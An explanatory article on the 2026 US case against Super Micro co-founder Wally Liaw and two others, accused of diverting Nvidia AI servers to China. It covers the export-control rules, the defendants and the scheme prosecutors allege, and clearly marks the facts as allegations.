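# The man accused of helping smuggle $2.5 billion of AI chips to China

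## What is the case about, and why do these chips need a license to go to China?

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the Californian company Super Micro Computer, with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. They charged two other men with him: Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a firm in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the three men's direction, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Super Micro is not charged. Liaw pleaded not guilty (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling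 Case*, 2026). Sun pleaded guilty in October, and Chang was a fugitive when the charges became public. Liaw's trial will not begin before March 2027 (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026).

The charges come in an indictment, a formal accusation by a grand jury. This panel of citizens hears the prosecution's evidence in private, normally without the defense, and decides whether it justifies a trial, not whether the accused is guilty. An indictment can therefore contain many pages of dates, sums and messages that the defense has not yet challenged. In a footnote to its announcement, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York asks readers to treat every fact described as an allegation.

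Only a defendant's own guilty plea or a verdict against them can establish their guilt. Sun admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A jury will still have to weigh the evidence against Liaw for itself.

### From Nvidia to the data center

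The goods in dispute are AI chips, also called GPUs (graphics processing units, because engineers first built them to draw images on screens). An ordinary processor handles a modest number of tasks at once, each quickly, while a GPU does thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Training or running an AI model consists mostly of huge numbers of these calculations. The same chips can be used for a chatbot, a weather model or a weapons simulation. *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Department of Justice release about another case, describes two of the chips at issue here as having both civilian and military uses.

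Buyers mostly get the chips inside AI servers, which are computers that hold several AI chips, usually eight, along with ordinary processors, memory, networking equipment and cooling. A data center is a building full of servers, with the power supply and air or liquid cooling to keep them running.

A chip changes hands several times on its way to China. Nvidia designs it in the United States, and TSMC fabricates it in Taiwan. Equipment makers then assemble the finished hardware, which may pass through a web of resellers, as Jacobs describes in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. Super Micro is one of these equipment makers. It builds servers in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, according to its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), and has annual sales of around $40 billion. It makes no AI chips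 and depends on Nvidia for them. Its chief executive used to visit Nvidia's offices to press for more, according to employees interviewed for the Hindustan Times article *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*.

The server maker may sell directly to a data center operator or to a distributor, which resells the equipment. The operator may use the servers itself or rent out their computing power over the internet to customers in another country. By then Nvidia can be three or four transactions away from whoever is using its chip.

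Under US export law, the license requirement covers the chips and any server that contains them, and it applies to reexports as well as exports. A reexport is a shipment of a US-controlled product from one foreign country to another, so a server that has already left California for Taiwan still needs a US license before it can go on to China.

### How the rules grew

An export license is permission from the US Commerce Department to send a controlled product to a given country or buyer. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides on applications. Until January 2026, the bureau applied a "presumption of denial" to exports of the chips in this case to China, so it would refuse a license unless the applicant gave it a reason not to. A company could apply but was unlikely to succeed, and the Department of Justice even called exporting such chips to China "strictly prohibited".

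The US introduced the controls in October 2022. Reuters, in *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*, calls them the biggest shift in decades in US policy on sending technology to China. The controls restricted chips above certain performance thresholds, and chip designers responded with products that fell just below them. A year later, Washington tightened the rules to cover those products. It also extended the restrictions to countries in the Middle East and to overseas companies headquartered in China, so that Chinese firms could not take delivery through a foreign branch.

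In January 2025 the Biden administration went further and imposed a worldwide license requirement. In May, days before the rule was due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Officials did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, when they replaced it with one that requires licenses for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and two other countries.

This left a gap that matters for the Liaw case. Throughout 2024 and 2025, a data center company in much of Southeast Asia could buy Nvidia's best chips without a license, as long as it was not Chinese and the chips were not going to China. The end user, the company that would run the servers, therefore determined whether a sale was ordinary or one that Washington would almost certainly have refused. Prosecutors accuse the three men of creating paperwork that named a Southeast Asian firm as the end user when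 the real customers were in China.

The indictment mentions three chips, the H100, the H200 and the B200, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the document. The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. The B200 belongs to the next generation, Blackwell, and is considerably more powerful than either. In 2024 and 2025 the differences had little legal importance, because all three chips were subject to the same license requirement and presumption of denial, but the differences have mattered more since.

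| Chip | Generation | Direct export to China, 2024 and 2025 | Direct export to China since January 15, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Hopper | License required, presumption of denial | License required, case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions |
| H200 | Hopper, with more memory | License required, presumption of denial | License required, case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions |
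| B200 | Blackwell | License required, presumption of denial | No change |

### The H200 approval and its limits

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The legal text followed in January, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a license, but officials now review applications for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case.

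A chip qualifies for the new policy if its "total processing performance" is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Blackwell chips do not qualify. Total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation so that chips working at different levels of precision can be compared on one scale. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between the chip and its memory.

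The conditions are fairly strict. An exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay chips for any American customer, and that it will ship no more than half as much of the product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer has to screen the chips' users, including anyone who logs in remotely. An independent American laboratory has to test samples before the chips leave. Eligible H200s also incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

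Although the US approved chip exports to China quickly, deliveries were slow. The administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported by Reuters. Yet in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that very few H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Part of the reason was that Beijing restricts H200 imports to get Chinese companies to use Chinese processors. The first deliveries to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent came in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending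 permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express.

Sales did pick up, and Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper products for China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping them, without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia made this decision itself, while the case-by-case policy was still in place. The halt may not last, because the chief executive who had lobbied for these sales, Jensen Huang, is back at the company. He lost the job in November over his private conduct but returned to Nvidia later that month.

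None of this makes the shipments in the indictment lawful. An exporter has to follow the rules in force on the day the goods move, and prosecutors place the purchases in 2024 and 2025, before the new policy existed. The alleged shipments would break today's rules too. The January rule still requires a license for China, and according to the Department of Justice, neither the defendants nor Super Micro ever held one. The softer review covers only direct exports from the United States, not the route through Taiwan and Southeast Asia that prosecutors describe. Reexports of the same chips to China remain under a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Any B200s would also exceed the performance limit.

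The change could still affect the trial, because a defense lawyer may well ask how dangerous the H200 was if the government began to license it so soon afterwards. But that question is about how serious the alleged offense was, not whether the exporter needed a license.

### Are the controls worth having?

The government's stated reason for requiring a license is military. The Commerce Department restricts products that could contribute significantly to another country's military potential or to nuclear proliferation. According to the Department of Justice, the Commerce Department has formally determined that transferring advanced AI chips to China "poses an unacceptable risk to national security". Officials also say openly that they want American companies to stay ahead in AI, which depends partly on computing power.

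Critics answer that the policy makes American companies lose a large market to Chinese rivals. Huang made this case for years. The figures most often quoted in support, which appear in Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025), show China's share of Nvidia's revenue falling from 26% in 2021 to 7.6% in the first nine months of 2025. But the same table shows sales to China rising from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024. China's share shrank because Nvidia's business elsewhere grew much faster. Nvidia would presumably have sold more to China without the controls, but we can't tell from the percentages how much more.

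The point about Chinese rivals is harder to dismiss. Chinese companies stepped up work on their own AI chips after the 2022 rules, and Huawei's Ascend 910C made real progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. James reported that domestic chips led the Chinese market by August 2026. Officials in Washington had accepted part of this argument by the time they allowed H200 sales. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced the January rule, Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

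The United States later allowed some sales, but the Chinese government held the chips at the border to protect its own industry. This suggests that selling chips to China does little to discourage its government from building substitutes. Beijing might have been less determined to build them if the United States had never cut off the supply in 2022, but there is no way to test that.

Supporters of the controls can also point to Chinese companies' strong continuing demand for the hardware. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that rented access to chips abroad provides 24% of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. When Washington moved in November 2026 to restrict such rentals, Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI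 chips to China as pressure mounts*. Hopper chips also remain important despite their age. The same institute found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters in the world relied mainly on them in December 2025, which is a reason to take seriously the experts who opposed the H200 approval.

Both sides of this argument assume that the controls keep chips out of China. If servers went there on the scale that prosecutors allege, China gained the computing power anyway, and the US government had no say in who received it.

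## Who is the man accused, and who was charged with him?

Liaw was 71 when federal agents arrested him in California on March 19, 2026. He was then a director of Super Micro and its senior vice president of business development. He is an American citizen from Fremont, near the company's headquarters in San Jose. Bloomberg called the case the highest-profile US action against alleged smuggling of AI technology to China, presumably in large part because of Liaw's seniority.

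### A founder who left and came back

Liaw founded Super Micro in 1993 with Charles Liang, who still runs it, and Liang's wife, Sara Liu, according to Fortune (2026). He worked in sales, and by November 2017 he was a director, the company's secretary and its vice president of international sales, as Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer, Inc. — Director's Dealing 2017* (2017) shows.

Two months later, on January 30, 2018, Supermicro (2018) announced that Liaw had resigned from his job and his board seat. The chief financial officer and the head of worldwide sales resigned too. The company also said it did not know when it would file its overdue annual report or whether it would have to correct its earlier accounts. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* that Liaw's departure followed an investigation by the board's audit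 committee.

The accounting trouble eventually led to Super Micro's removal from the Nasdaq stock exchange. Trading stopped in August 2018, and the delisting lasted from March 2019 to January 2020, according to an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. The company had been unable to file its regular financial reports for nearly two years. In 2020 it had to pay a $17.5 million penalty.

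It is unclear how much of this was Liaw's doing. Resigning after an investigation does not amount to admitting wrongdoing, and the affair concerned bookkeeping rather than exports. American courts also generally keep a defendant's past from the jury if its only use is to suggest bad character.

His return is more relevant to the present case. According to Gerut, Liaw came back as a business development adviser in May 2021, became a full-time senior executive again in August 2022 and rejoined the board in December 2023. The US introduced its chip controls two months after he became an executive again, and the purchases described in the indictment began in 2024, soon after he rejoined the board.

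Liaw therefore had two roles that could conflict. As an executive he was supposed to bring in business, while as a director he shared responsibility for supervising the company's managers, including those who checked its exports. As orders grew from the Southeast Asian buyer, which prosecutors call Company-1, Super Micro's compliance staff put some shipments on hold, and Liaw and Chang tried to get the holds lifted, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. If so, the compliance staff were delaying sales that a founder and director of the company wanted. That alone would not prove that Liaw knew where the servers were going, because a sales executive may also press for the release of a lawful order.

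Prosecutors say Liaw did know. They allege that he and Chang worked closely with brokers who had customers in China, and that the two men told Company-1's executives to place the orders. Liaw also pushed Company-1 to order more, including servers with the powerful B200 chip, according to the account of the indictment in TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*. The article calls the defendants "masterminds", a word that does not appear in the announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. In the announcement, prosecutors describe Liaw and Chang as having the same role in directing the orders and do not say which of them, if either, came up with the plan.

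Liaw also had personal ties to the company. Gerut describes him as a close confidant of Liang and Liu. Two of Liang's brothers run Ablecom and Compuware, Taiwanese firms that received about $983 million from Super Micro over three fiscal years. One of Liaw's siblings owns 11.7% of Ablecom and 8.7% of Compuware. These holdings gave Liaw's family a financial stake in Super Micro's success, but they are not evidence of smuggling, and the indictment names neither firm.

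Super Micro went through a second accounting crisis while Liaw was on the board. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned in October 2024, writing that it could no longer rely on what management and the audit committee told it. In December, a special committee of one director reported that it found no evidence of fraud. According to the prosecutors' timeline, Company-1 had begun buying servers by then.

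Liaw's second departure was much faster than his first. Super Micro put him on leave the day he was arrested, and he resigned from the board the next day, according to the company's *Super Micro Computer Announces Resignation of Board Member Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw* (2026). Within a week, Liang told shareholders and customers that the company had cut ties with all three defendants.

### The manager and the "fixer"

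Only two of the three defendants, Liaw and Chang, were Super Micro employees. News reports often describe all three as employees, as TechRadar does in its headline, although its article later calls Sun a contractor. The company and the prosecutors describe Chang's job differently.

| | Liaw | Chang | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in March 2026 | 71 | 53 | 44 |
| Citizenship | United States | Taiwan | Taiwan |
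| Position, according to prosecutors | Co-founder, director, senior vice president | General manager in the Taiwan office | Outside broker and "fixer" |
| Position, according to Super Micro | Director, senior vice president | Sales manager in Taiwan | Contractor |
| Super Micro's first response | Put him on leave | Put him on leave | Ended his contract |
| Whereabouts when the charges became public | Under arrest in California | Fugitive | Under arrest in California |

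Chang's title could matter at a trial because a general manager may have authority over staff and shipments that a sales manager lacks. Supermicro has an obvious interest in making his job sound less important. But prosecutors call him "a general manager" in the Taiwan office, which does not necessarily mean that he ran it, though some reports assume he did.

Chang's location also mattered because the alleged route took many of the servers through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, where he worked. He also allegedly did much of the work of deceiving Super Micro's own inspectors. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, he worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases. The leases were supposed to show that Company-1 had enough data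 center space for all the servers it was buying.

Chang had still not appeared in the case when Sun pleaded guilty in October, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*, which relays a Taipei Times report. His absence leaves a gap in the evidence about Liaw, because prosecutors say the two men directed the orders together.

Sun's alleged work was more hands-on. Prosecutors say that before a Commerce Department inspection, he and another broker, whom they call Broker-1, prepared non-working replicas of the servers in a warehouse to convince inspectors that the real machines were still there. Surveillance cameras recorded the two men at work, and prosecutors published some of the images. Liaw continued to deny the charges, Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, but Sun made a deal with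 prosecutors. The recordings may help explain why the two men responded differently.

Super Micro confirmed in a filing with the SEC, Supermicro (2026), that Sun was a contractor and that it had ended the relationship, but the filing's description of the charges does not explain what the company had hired him to do. If the prosecutors are right, he was helping Chinese customers get around Super Micro's export checks while under contract with the company. His job title does not show whether anyone there besides Liaw and Chang knew about his other work.

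The indictment does not charge some of the people prosecutors describe as taking part, including Broker-1 and the Company-1 executives who allegedly placed the orders and helped prepare false documents. Prosecutors sometimes leave people out of an indictment because those people are cooperating or because the evidence against them is weaker. Prosecutors in this case have not said whether either reason applies.

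### What did they stand to gain?

Prosecutors have offered one motive, that the defendants wanted to increase Super Micro's sales. Jay Clayton, the US attorney for the Southern District of New York, whose office brought the case, said that they lied "all to drive sales and generate revenues". He also said that such schemes generate "billions of dollars in ill-gotten gains", but a company's revenue is not a defendant's personal gain. His office's announcement mentions no bribe, commission or other personal payment to any of the three men.

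Company-1 accounted for one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China. An executive in charge of business development would normally get some credit for a customer that large, and perhaps a bonus, though prosecutors have not said that Liaw received one.

His clearest financial interest was his shares. In May 2025 he held about 15.3 million of them, nearly all indirectly, according to Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer, Inc. — Director's Dealing 2025* (2025), a copy of a disclosure that directors must file. Indirect holdings are shares owned through, for example, a trust or a relative. Gerut puts Liaw's stake at 2.6% of the company, which made him one of its largest individual shareholders outside the Liang family. The stake was worth about $464 million when he was arrested, according to Boing Boing's *Super Micro co-founder charged with smuggling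 $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI chips*, which cites Forbes.

If Super Micro kept a tenth of the $2.5 billion in alleged sales as profit, Liaw's share as a 2.6% owner would be roughly $6.5 million. A tenth is probably generous, because the company has to buy its most expensive parts from Nvidia. The effect on the stock price could have been greater, because investors also pay for growth. If the price moved in proportion to revenue, a twentieth of the revenue would account for about $23 million of Liaw's holding.

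These sums are small next to the $464 million he already had. Super Micro's shares fell roughly 12% in after-hours trading on news of the arrest. A holding of that size would lose more than $50 million, about twice the higher estimate of what the sales were worth to him.

Liaw's lawyers could use figures like these to argue that a rich man in his seventies had little to gain from smuggling and a lot to lose. I would not put much weight on that argument by itself.

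That argument has an obvious weakness, because people who break the law seldom expect to get caught, and someone who has spent decades in sales may want a big order for the status it brings. Prosecutors have to prove what Liaw did and what he knew, but not his motive.

The office's national security unit and its Securities and Commodities Fraud Task Force are handling the case. None of the charges in the March indictment concerns securities fraud, though the task force's involvement might suggest an interest in how the sales affected Super Micro's stock.

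Even less is known about what Chang and Sun earned. Sales managers often receive bonuses and brokers are usually paid on commission, but prosecutors have not published a figure for either man. They may give one for Sun at his sentencing, since US prosecutors often ask the court to confiscate the proceeds of a crime.

The price that the Chinese customers paid is also missing. Buyers who could not get the servers legally may well have paid more than Company-1 did, and the difference would have gone to Company-1, the brokers or anyone they shared it with. If prosecutors can trace some of that money to Liaw, they will have a much simpler motive to present to a jury than a founder's wish to increase his company's sales.

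## How did the alleged scheme work?

Prosecutors filed the indictment under seal on March 17, 2026, and the court made it public two days later, when agents arrested Liaw and Sun. It alleges that Company-1 repeated the same type of purchase through 2024 and 2025, and that there was a growing effort to hide that the servers had gone to China. Each purchase at first looked like ordinary trade, with a firm in Southeast Asia ordering servers, paying for them and taking delivery. Whether Liaw committed a crime depends on what he knew about where the servers went next. Almost all the published evidence about this comes from messages he sent or received.

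### One order from start to finish

Prosecutors say an order began with a customer in China who wanted servers that Super Micro had no license to send there. Brokers such as Sun and Broker-1 had such customers and worked closely with Liaw and Chang. The group used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers Company-1 should order and where in China they should go, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

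Those conversations could be the most important evidence in the case. A sales executive may not know where a customer's goods end up, but anyone who discusses a delivery location in China knows that the servers are not staying in Southeast Asia. In their announcement, though, prosecutors attribute the conversations to "the defendants" as a group, along with brokers and Company-1's executives, and do not say who wrote the messages about destinations. If Sun and Broker-1 wrote them to each other, the messages prove little about Liaw.

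Liaw and Chang then allegedly told Company-1's executives to place the order, and the executives sent Super Micro a purchase order in Company-1's name. Super Micro still had to approve the allocation, the number of servers it would set aside for Company-1. To get that approval, the defendants and the executives allegedly prepared false records and sent false messages presenting Company-1 as the end user.

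Investigators can test whether a record is false without interpreting anyone's tone, as they might have to with messages. They can check a lease with the landlord or visit the address given for a data center. They still have to show which defendants knew the records were false.

Company-1's payments passed through banks in the Southern District of New York, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. This presumably helps explain why Manhattan prosecutors are handling a case about a Californian manufacturer and warehouses in Asia. They can probably also use the bank records to prove the purchases without relying on witnesses' memories.

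Prosecutors say Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, though they do not claim that every server was assembled there. The company shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. The shipments to Taiwan required no disguise, because transfers between the company's own sites would hardly attract attention. Chang worked in the Taiwan office, but the prosecutors' announcement does not link him to any specific task in moving the goods. Super Micro's shipping records should cover the journey up to the delivery to Company-1.

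After delivery, Company-1 allegedly began disguising the servers by having a shipping and logistics company move them from Super Micro's packaging into unmarked boxes. The original boxes carried labels and serial numbers, so anyone handling them could see what was inside. Company-1 allegedly consulted the defendants before having the servers repackaged.

The repacking is the hardest step in the order to explain innocently. A business moving expensive computers to its own data center has little reason to transfer them from the manufacturer's packaging to plain boxes. The logistics company's workers could be useful witnesses, though prosecutors have not named the company or said whether its staff knew what they were packing. Repacking would also have left Company-1 with empty Super Micro boxes. The dummy servers were later in Super Micro boxes, but prosecutors do not say where those boxes came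 from.

Prosecutors have published much less about the last leg. Their announcement says the unmarked boxes went to China but mentions no port, carrier or customs declaration.

### The rush before May 13

Company-1 was not an especially large customer at first. In the fiscal year ending June 2024, it ranked 11th among Super Micro's customers worldwide, with $99.7 million in revenue, according to the indictment as reported in Gerut's *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (2026). That was about 0.7% of Super Micro's revenue for the year, which totaled $14.9 billion according to City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), a lawsuit by a Florida pension fund that owned Super Micro shares.

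*Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*, an article in the Russian trade publication ServerNews, instead describes the $99.7 million as revenue from the fourth fiscal quarter alone. Either way, most of the $2.5 billion in purchases must have come after the middle of 2024.

Liaw allegedly drove much of that growth. In January 2025, Washington announced the worldwide license requirement, which would take effect on May 13. Liaw then texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A few days later he wrote that Super Micro could ship "all your 512 x B200 by Feb" and again urged the executive to hurry.

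Gerut interprets the 512 as a number of chips, which would be 64 servers at eight chips each. If Liaw meant 512 servers, the order would have contained 4,096 chips. Server makers and their customers count both ways, so confirming which he meant would require the purchase order.

These texts can be read innocently. The new rule would have required a license for sales to much of Southeast Asia, even to a buyer that really intended to keep its servers, so any sales executive with a customer there had a reason to ship before the deadline. The January messages are good evidence that Liaw was pushing for sales and was closely involved in Company-1's orders, but they contain no mention of China.

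Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, right up to the deadline. These alleged shipments fit the prosecutors' theory better, though they do not rule out the innocent one. A buyer stocking up for its own data centers would also have taken large deliveries that spring, but it would not have sent them on to China within weeks.

In March 2025, the same executive sent Liaw a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and added, "I'm very concerned Wally." According to Gerut, Liaw tried to calm the executive down, then kept asking about orders.

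This exchange is more damaging to Liaw than the January texts because it brought the subject of smuggling to China directly to his attention. A customer that still has all its servers has less reason to worry about such an article, though a fast-growing buyer in Southeast Asia might worry anyway because it could expect investigators to take an interest in it. Liaw's exact words would help to decide between these readings, but Gerut only paraphrases his reply. If Liaw told the executive that an honest company had nothing to fear, that would support his defense, while saying that nobody would find out would come close to a confession.

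In August 2025, one of the brokers sent Liaw a link to a Department of Justice press release about new arrests for chip smuggling, and Liaw replied with a row of sobbing-face emojis. Prosecutors say he then kept working with Chang and Sun. The emojis could express fear, sympathy or a joke, and a jury is unlikely to convict anyone on them. But the broker's message makes it difficult for Liaw to claim he was unaware of smuggling in his industry, and it shows that the broker thought the news would interest him.

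Prosecutors chose these messages from what may be a very large number. The defense can show the jury the surrounding conversation, and some of the messages may look different in context.

### A "friendly" auditor

Super Micro's compliance team put holds on Company-1's shipments and also began an audit of the customer. Gerut dates the audit to late 2024. Hagens Berman, a law firm involved in the shareholder litigation against Super Micro, dates it to October.

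The audit was meant to establish whether Company-1 was the real end user, which depended on whether it had the servers and somewhere to run them. Chang allegedly dealt with the first question by choosing the "friendly" auditor, a Super Micro employee.

The significance of the word "friendly" depends on who used it. If Chang used it in a message, he will struggle to explain why an export inspection needed a friendly auditor. If prosecutors chose it, they will need to show what the auditor did wrong, such as skipping a warehouse or accepting a document without reading it. They have not charged the auditor, who could have been friendly with a colleague in Taiwan without knowing about a smuggling scheme.

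Chang allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data center space for the servers it ordered. Thousands of AI servers need a data center, so comparing a customer's orders with its data center capacity is a quick way to spot a buyer that can't be using everything it buys.

The pension fund's lawyers also connect Liaw to the leases, citing texts from the indictment in which he told people at Company-1 to have data center leases in place "in case [of an] audit later" (brackets in the lawyers' version). The fund has a financial interest in showing that Liaw knew about the diversion, because its claim against him requires proof that he misled investors knowingly or recklessly.

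Even so, the message is among the more important ones because it suggests that Liaw was thinking about what an auditor would want to see. His lawyers can argue that a good salesman tells a customer to get its paperwork in order, and that real leases would satisfy an auditor too. That argument works only if Liaw believed the leases were real. A message in which someone told him they were not would defeat it, but prosecutors have not published one.

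In December 2024, Reuters and The Information reported that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and other large distributors to make spot checks on customers in Southeast Asia to see whether they still had their servers, according to City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System. If prosecutors are right, many of Company-1's servers were already in China or on their way there by then.

### Warehouses full of dummy servers

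Super Micro scheduled a stricter audit of Company-1 for August 2025 to confirm that the servers were physically there. A friendly colleague and leases would no longer be enough to pass. Prosecutors say the real servers had already left for China.

Sun and Chang allegedly filled the gap with dummy servers, non-working replicas packed in Super Micro boxes and arranged in warehouses that Company-1 used for storage. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels cannot tell whether they contain working chips. Opening a few boxes to look at the components, or switching a machine on, would make the replicas much harder to pass off as real.

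Sun said the operation would need about 100 people, according to Gerut's account of the indictment. He planned for forklift operators, arranged meals and wanted a 20-person shuttle bus to carry workers between their hotel and the warehouse so that they could take short breaks. Details like these help the prosecution because outsiders can confirm them through hotel bookings and bus company invoices, and the workers could testify about what was in the boxes.

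After the audit, Sun texted Liaw that it had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. If each unit was supposed to be an eight-chip server, the auditors recorded nearly 17,000 chips as present. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" New orders followed within days.

Accounts differ on how many of these units were fake. Gerut writes of hundreds of dummy servers in August, while the U.S. Attorney's Office says the defendants staged thousands for inspection. Sun's figure of 2,107 was the size of the audit across the three warehouses, and some of those units may have been real servers that had not yet left. If all of them were replicas, his figure would fit the larger number.

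Prosecutors also say that Super Micro's compliance worker was elsewhere during the August inspection, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. By that account, the replicas did not fool a careful inspector, because the worker was not looking at them. It is strange that the group would have 100 people arrange thousands of boxes if it could persuade the worker to stay away. Perhaps the dummies were there in case the worker turned up after all, or to be photographed for the audit file.

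Liaw's "spectacular" may have expressed a salesman's pleasure that his biggest new customer had just passed an audit, especially if the audit had been holding up orders. But if he knew that the boxes contained replicas, he was celebrating a successful fraud.

Liaw received photographs of the staged dummy servers, according to the pension fund's complaint, and these could settle whether he knew the servers were fake. A photograph of closed Super Micro boxes would not have shown him this, since real servers come in the same boxes. A photograph of an empty casing, or one sent with a message about replicas, would be very strong evidence that he knew. Prosecutors have released photographs from a warehouse that Company-1 rented for the August audit, but they do not say whether these are the ones Liaw saw.

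### What did the hair dryer do?

The next visitor, in December 2025, was an officer from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The officer came to carry out a post-shipment verification, an end-use check on goods that have already left the exporter, to see whether the servers Company-1 had bought were where the company said they were.

Company-1 had kept at least some of the dummies from August, and the group allegedly used them again. Before the inspection, Sun and Broker-1 went to a rented warehouse and took dummies out of their boxes. They used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers on both the boxes and the dummies, then packed the dummies back into Super Micro boxes.

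The hair dryer has become the best-known detail of the case. Warm air softens the glue on a sticker, so the sticker comes off in one piece and can be put on something else. Each server has its own serial number, and an officer can compare the numbers in a warehouse with those on export records. A replica with the wrong number would expose the scheme even if it looked perfect.

Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* says that workers moved serial-number stickers from the real servers to the dummies, and ServerNews gives the same account. The U.S. Attorney's Office mentions only the boxes and the dummy servers in its announcement, and says the real servers had already gone to China before the staging for Super Micro's auditors. By December they had probably been gone for months. Sun and Broker-1 were more likely relabeling old dummies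 to match the particular servers the officer was coming to see, although prosecutors have not said so.

Constantin published stills from the surveillance video that show people working beside large cardboard boxes. White circles mark Sun on the left and Broker-1 on the right. The stills alone would not convince a skeptic, because people handle boxes in warehouses for many reasons. The full recording should be far better evidence, since it would show what came out of the boxes and what the men did with the stickers.

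Sun also met the officer. He allegedly introduced himself as "Michael", said he worked for Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions. The Indian Express reports that the charges against him include making false statements to the officer about servers that were already in China. A false name is hard to explain as a misunderstanding, and the officer can testify about it directly.

The evidence of concealment is strongest for December, at least against Sun, who has since pleaded guilty, because it includes video and an eyewitness account. The December evidence against Liaw is weaker, since he is not one of the two people circled in the images and Gerut's account of the inspection includes no message from him. Prosecutors can argue that he had joined a conspiracy that included this concealment, but they would need other evidence to show that he knew about the inspection.

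It is also unclear whether the deception worked. Prosecutors call it "an attempt to pass an inspection" in their announcement but do not give the result. The indictment followed about three months later, which is quick for a case with this many documents. The officer may have become suspicious in the warehouse, or investigators may already have been watching Company-1 when they arranged the visit.

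### From the first orders to the arrests

The starting date is uncertain. In the indictment made public in March 2026, prosecutors allege sales to Company-1 from about 2024. The Indian Express, reporting on Sun's guilty plea, says the conspiracy began around October 2023. Sun admitted four counts, but prosecutors had announced only three in March, so the earlier date may come from a newer version of the charges. Both dates could be right if the group spent a few months planning before Company-1 began to buy. The United States also tightened its chip controls in October 2023, which gave Chinese buyers a new reason to look for other suppliers.

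In the timeline below, everything before March 2026 is an allegation unless the evidence column indicates otherwise.

| Date | Event | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|
| Around October 2023 | Sun and others begin conspiring to send servers to China | Charges against Sun, who pleaded guilty |
| 2024 | Company-1 begins buying servers and becomes Super Micro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024 | Revenue figure in the indictment |
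| October 2024 | Super Micro's compliance team audits Company-1, and Chang arranges for a "friendly" auditor | Account in the indictment |
| January 2025 | Liaw urges Company-1 to take deliveries, including B200s, before May 13 | Text messages |
| March 2025 | A Company-1 executive sends Liaw an article about chip smuggling | Text messages |
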